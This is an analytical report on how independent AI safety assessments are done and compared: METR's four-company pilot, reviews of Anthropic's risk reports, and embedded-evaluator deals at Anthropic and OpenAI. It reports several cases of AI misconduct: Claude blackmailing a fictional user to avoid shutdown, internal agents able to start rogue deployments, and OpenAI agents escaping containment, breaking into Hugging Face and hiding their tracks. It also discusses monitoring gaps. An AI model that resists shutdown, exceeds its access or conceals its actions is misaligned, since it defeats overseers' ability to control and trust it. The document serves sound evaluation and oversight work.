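Disputes over tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want, support this point. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a July 2025 paper in which UK AISI found that many such tests relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated claims. UK AISI compared them with 1970s studies in which researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Anthropic's researchers had as much access to Claude as anyone when they showed that it would blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut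 down. Much of the press coverage left out that they had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to produce this behaviour. The researchers reasonably defended the test as a demonstration of what a model can do, but it could not show how often a model would behave this way in normal use.

Apollo's GPT-5.5 test included a control version that lacked the incentive, which gave a result of 0%. Without that control, readers could not have known whether the 52% result with the incentive was a reaction to it or the model's usual level of suspicion.

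Evidence from inside a model needs similar checks. Suppose a detector that reads activations flags awareness in 6.5% of samples. If it catches 80% of real cases but also flags 5% of samples where there is no awareness, the true rate x satisfies

0.8x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.065,

so x is only 2%. These error rates are invented, but an assessor who doesn't know the real ones can't turn the detector's output into a reliable estimate.

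Wider access can make assessments harder to compare. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, introduces many more sources of variation. Two assessors who see only a model's answers to the same questions have few ways to disagree. If they can also choose which activations to analyse, which records to read and which staff to interview, they may reach different conclusions because they examined different evidence.

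## Audits across several companies and the terms for sharing data

An assessor can avoid part of this problem by asking several companies for the same evidence at once. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most other outside audits have covered one company at a time, on terms each assessor negotiated separately.

### METR's four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the AI agents that the four companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR used the same assessment window for all four companies, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It assessed companies rather than particular models, so the timing did not depend on product launches.

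The procedure had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and its pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
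4. METR wrote one public report covering all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR usually had less independence than this. Before it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

A company in the pilot could also leave silently at any point before it approved disclosures, and could redact or anonymise non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

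Because companies could leave silently, readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. If one left to avoid disclosing weak monitoring, a report on the other four would make the industry's monitoring look better than it was, even if every statement in the report were true.

METR reached a single conclusion about the four companies, that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

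Even without these diplomatic reasons, METR would have struggled to defend a ranking. Companies' answers to the same question are comparable only if every company counts the same thing. Suppose an assessor asks what share of internal agent activity each company monitors. Company A monitors 95% of its agents' sessions, but the other 5% are long sessions that produce 40% of the agents' text. A could truthfully answer 95%, counting sessions, or 60%, counting text. If Company B answers 80%, which company appears to have better monitoring depends on which figure A gives.

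METR also had deeper evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies. According to METR's publications list, one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. The pilot report includes these findings, and METR hoped to arrange similar exercises at other companies. Ranking the companies by known vulnerabilities would have penalised Anthropic for allowing the exercise.

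In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. It also lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities, but two people did the work instead of one, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee. If testers find vulnerabilities at a steady rate, two people should find about twice as many as one in the same period, even if the two companies' systems are equally secure. A comparison would need the same number of testers with similar skills and access.

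### Reviews of one company's risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports in which Anthropic argues that certain risks from its models are low. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. It also shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR could therefore judge whether the redactions hid anything important. However, in the 2025 review it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

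In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR based its review partly on non-public material, some of which Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. Because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, it published an updated review together with the original and explained the differences, so readers can see which criticisms METR made before the revision.

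The finding concerns the published argument, and the conclusion may be true even if that argument is weak. The finding is also poor evidence that Anthropic is riskier than its competitors, because a company that never publishes a risk report, or never asks an outsider to review one, will not receive this kind of criticism. To compare companies, METR would need to review reports from each of them that address the same risks.

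### Several reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports in August.

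OpenAI could use its own staff and records for as long as it wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team had three researchers and six days on site over three visits. They could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

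When the outside researchers confirmed a point in OpenAI's account, that was useful evidence that OpenAI had read and reported its records accurately, but weaker evidence that the records were complete. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to cover their tracks during the summer's incidents, and any event they successfully hid would be missing from every report based on the same logs. Hugging Face's records could provide a better check because they come from a different system.

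### Proposals for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators and companies then began to argue over the terms.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter has five conditions:

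- Evaluators should be independent and control their own reports. Developers should not own them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only a short list of interests, such as security and privacy.
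- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure if their findings are unwelcome.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The condition about differing conclusions would do the most to help readers compare assessments. Without it, they would have to work out from separate reports why two assessors disagreed. The letter does not propose common tests or units. It cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms.

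Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had published its own four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but the published report should then give results from before and after the fix. Otherwise, readers may compare one company's repaired system with another's unrepaired one.

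Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This fits OpenAI's approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or provide more evidence on them.

Apollo will apply its design in a pilot at OpenAI, where it will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly undermining its developer's intentions or controls:

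- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An assessor could check these claims at any developer, which would be a good start towards a common audit. If each developer wrote its own claims, the most cautious one might fail because its claims were ambitious, while a competitor passed with modest ones.

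The assessors would also have to report how many agent transcripts they searched and estimate what share of subversion attempts their searches catch. Suppose two assessors at different companies each search a random sample of transcripts and find no subversion, but one searches 10,000 and the other a million. If the searches catch every attempt, the true rate is below about 0.03% at the first company and 0.0003% at the second, at 95% confidence. If they catch only half, both limits double.

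### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

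ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. If Faculty applied the same methods at two developers, its results could link the two audits. Accenture's independence is harder to judge because it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so readers need to know what other dealings it has with the developers it audits.

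METR has more access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

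Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The embedded team must also keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could prevent a useful comparison with OpenAI, where METR will also have a team. If that team faces similar limits, nobody at METR will be able to compare the evidence from both companies, and METR will have to rely on what each team may publish.

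Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier, which only METR is known to have, adds access similar to an employee's.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR has reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research. This division suits their expertise, but it leaves no section that both review. If they shared even one short section, readers could see whether the two assessors apply the same standard for adequate evidence.

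### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are AI research labs, and Goodfire specialises in analysing the internals of models.

Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess the four claims, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

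Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before publishing something it learned from an employee, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule reduces the risk that Apollo will publish a misunderstanding or a rumour, but it also lets OpenAI keep true statements out of the report when an employee's account is the only evidence for them.

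Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the final report will list the access Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. Other assessors could easily do the same. If two assessors reached different verdicts, readers could then check whether they had asked for the same evidence but received different responses from the company.

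METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so Mowshowitz considers its role closer to contract work than to an outside audit.

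The table summarises the main terms, as the parties and press reports describe them.

| Assessor | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Payment | Sharing with other assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four-company pilot | Most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Public report needs no company approval | Companies can remove or anonymise non-public information | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Not mentioned |
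| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions | No company veto | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | METR's own funding | Closed even to METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only with approval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Employee-like access planned, but more limited than METR's in October | More limited than METR's | Not mentioned | Anthropic pays | Not mentioned |
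| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Two public reports | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Unredacted findings go to an oversight committee |

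None of these accounts mentions a right to pass evidence to another assessor. Transluce's arrangement comes closest, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. If the committee also received unredacted findings from Apollo or METR, it could compare them with Transluce's, but that would not replace a published comparison.

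Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

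OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a first pilot, but the restriction on interviews could distort the results more than redactions do. Assessors who object to a redaction know what it removed and can tell readers how it affects the conclusions, but if they never meet an employee who has a concern, they may not know that anything is missing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR and had not told him what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and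 he denied sharing its intellectual property.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust", and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without details of the alleged misconduct.

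The three wrote a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. In a staff memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may make OpenAI's remaining employees more cautious with assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic. If interviews uncovered more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI, that could be partly because Anthropic's employees spoke more freely. Assessors at both companies should therefore report how many people they interviewed, who chose them and whether a manager was present.

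### The White House accord and two California bills

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord has not yet led to common measures. In November, OpenAI still said that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, and it gave METR much narrower terms than Anthropic did.

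California legislators proposed regulating auditors in two 2025 bills. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies, each with its own plan, to certify AI developers. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. These rules could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither bill in its original form set common tests or units, so two approved bodies could have certified two developers on very different evidence.

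### Sharing results, questions and logs

In 2025 Scale AI and the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced a plan to let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes in other countries. Scale would run tests it had developed with the institute. Developers would avoid repeating similar tests for each government, and governments would need less testing infrastructure of their own. The partnership later produced DualChem, a private chemistry test. A shared benchmark is useful, but institutes still need a way to send each other results.

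If a model is tested once and every institute accepts the result, the institutes will agree, but they will also share any error in it. In the International Network's 2024 pilot, three institutes' scores on one benchmark had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If ten institutes tested a model separately and their scores varied by that much, their average would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. If all ten instead accepted one laboratory's result, the uncertainty would still be about 4.7 points.

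A small repeat test could catch many of the larger errors. Singapore's first score on the mathematics test in the same pilot was about six points too low. If a second institute had rerun 100 of the questions with a correct set-up, about six answers would have changed from wrong to right. Reading those transcripts would probably have revealed the cause.

Scale's plan also let developers decide whether to share their results, which could bias the shared record. For example, if a developer tests a model three times and shares only the best score, and scores vary with a standard deviation of two points, the shared score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Developers could prevent this by registering each test before it starts and sharing every result.

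A common data request is easier to introduce, because METR already has a questionnaire from its four-company pilot. OpenAI supplied updated answers to its key claims for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, so a company does not have to start again each time. Another assessor could send the same questions to other developers, but the answers would be comparable only if they used the same definitions and covered the same dates. For example, OpenAI's answers from June should not be compared with Google's from March, because both companies' models and safeguards may have changed in between. An assessor would also need to check some answers against internal records.

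Re-analysis of logs by a second assessor would provide the best check on an assessor's judgement, since both would be looking at the same behaviour. It could also show roughly how much they had missed. Suppose two teams independently search the same logs for serious incidents. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, the total is

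40 × 30/24 = 50.

The teams have found 46 different incidents between them, so about four remain unfound. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same incidents, as they might if they search with the same AI model. If 28 incidents appeared on both lists, for instance, the formula would give a total of only 43, which implies the teams had missed just one. The second team should therefore use a different model or have people read a random sample of the logs.

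Companies may object that each extra assessor increases the risk of a leak. They could reduce this risk by letting the second assessor work on the same secure premises and publish only the counts and the disagreements. Companies would still have to keep the logs, and the first assessor's agreement would have to allow someone else to see its notes and classifications.
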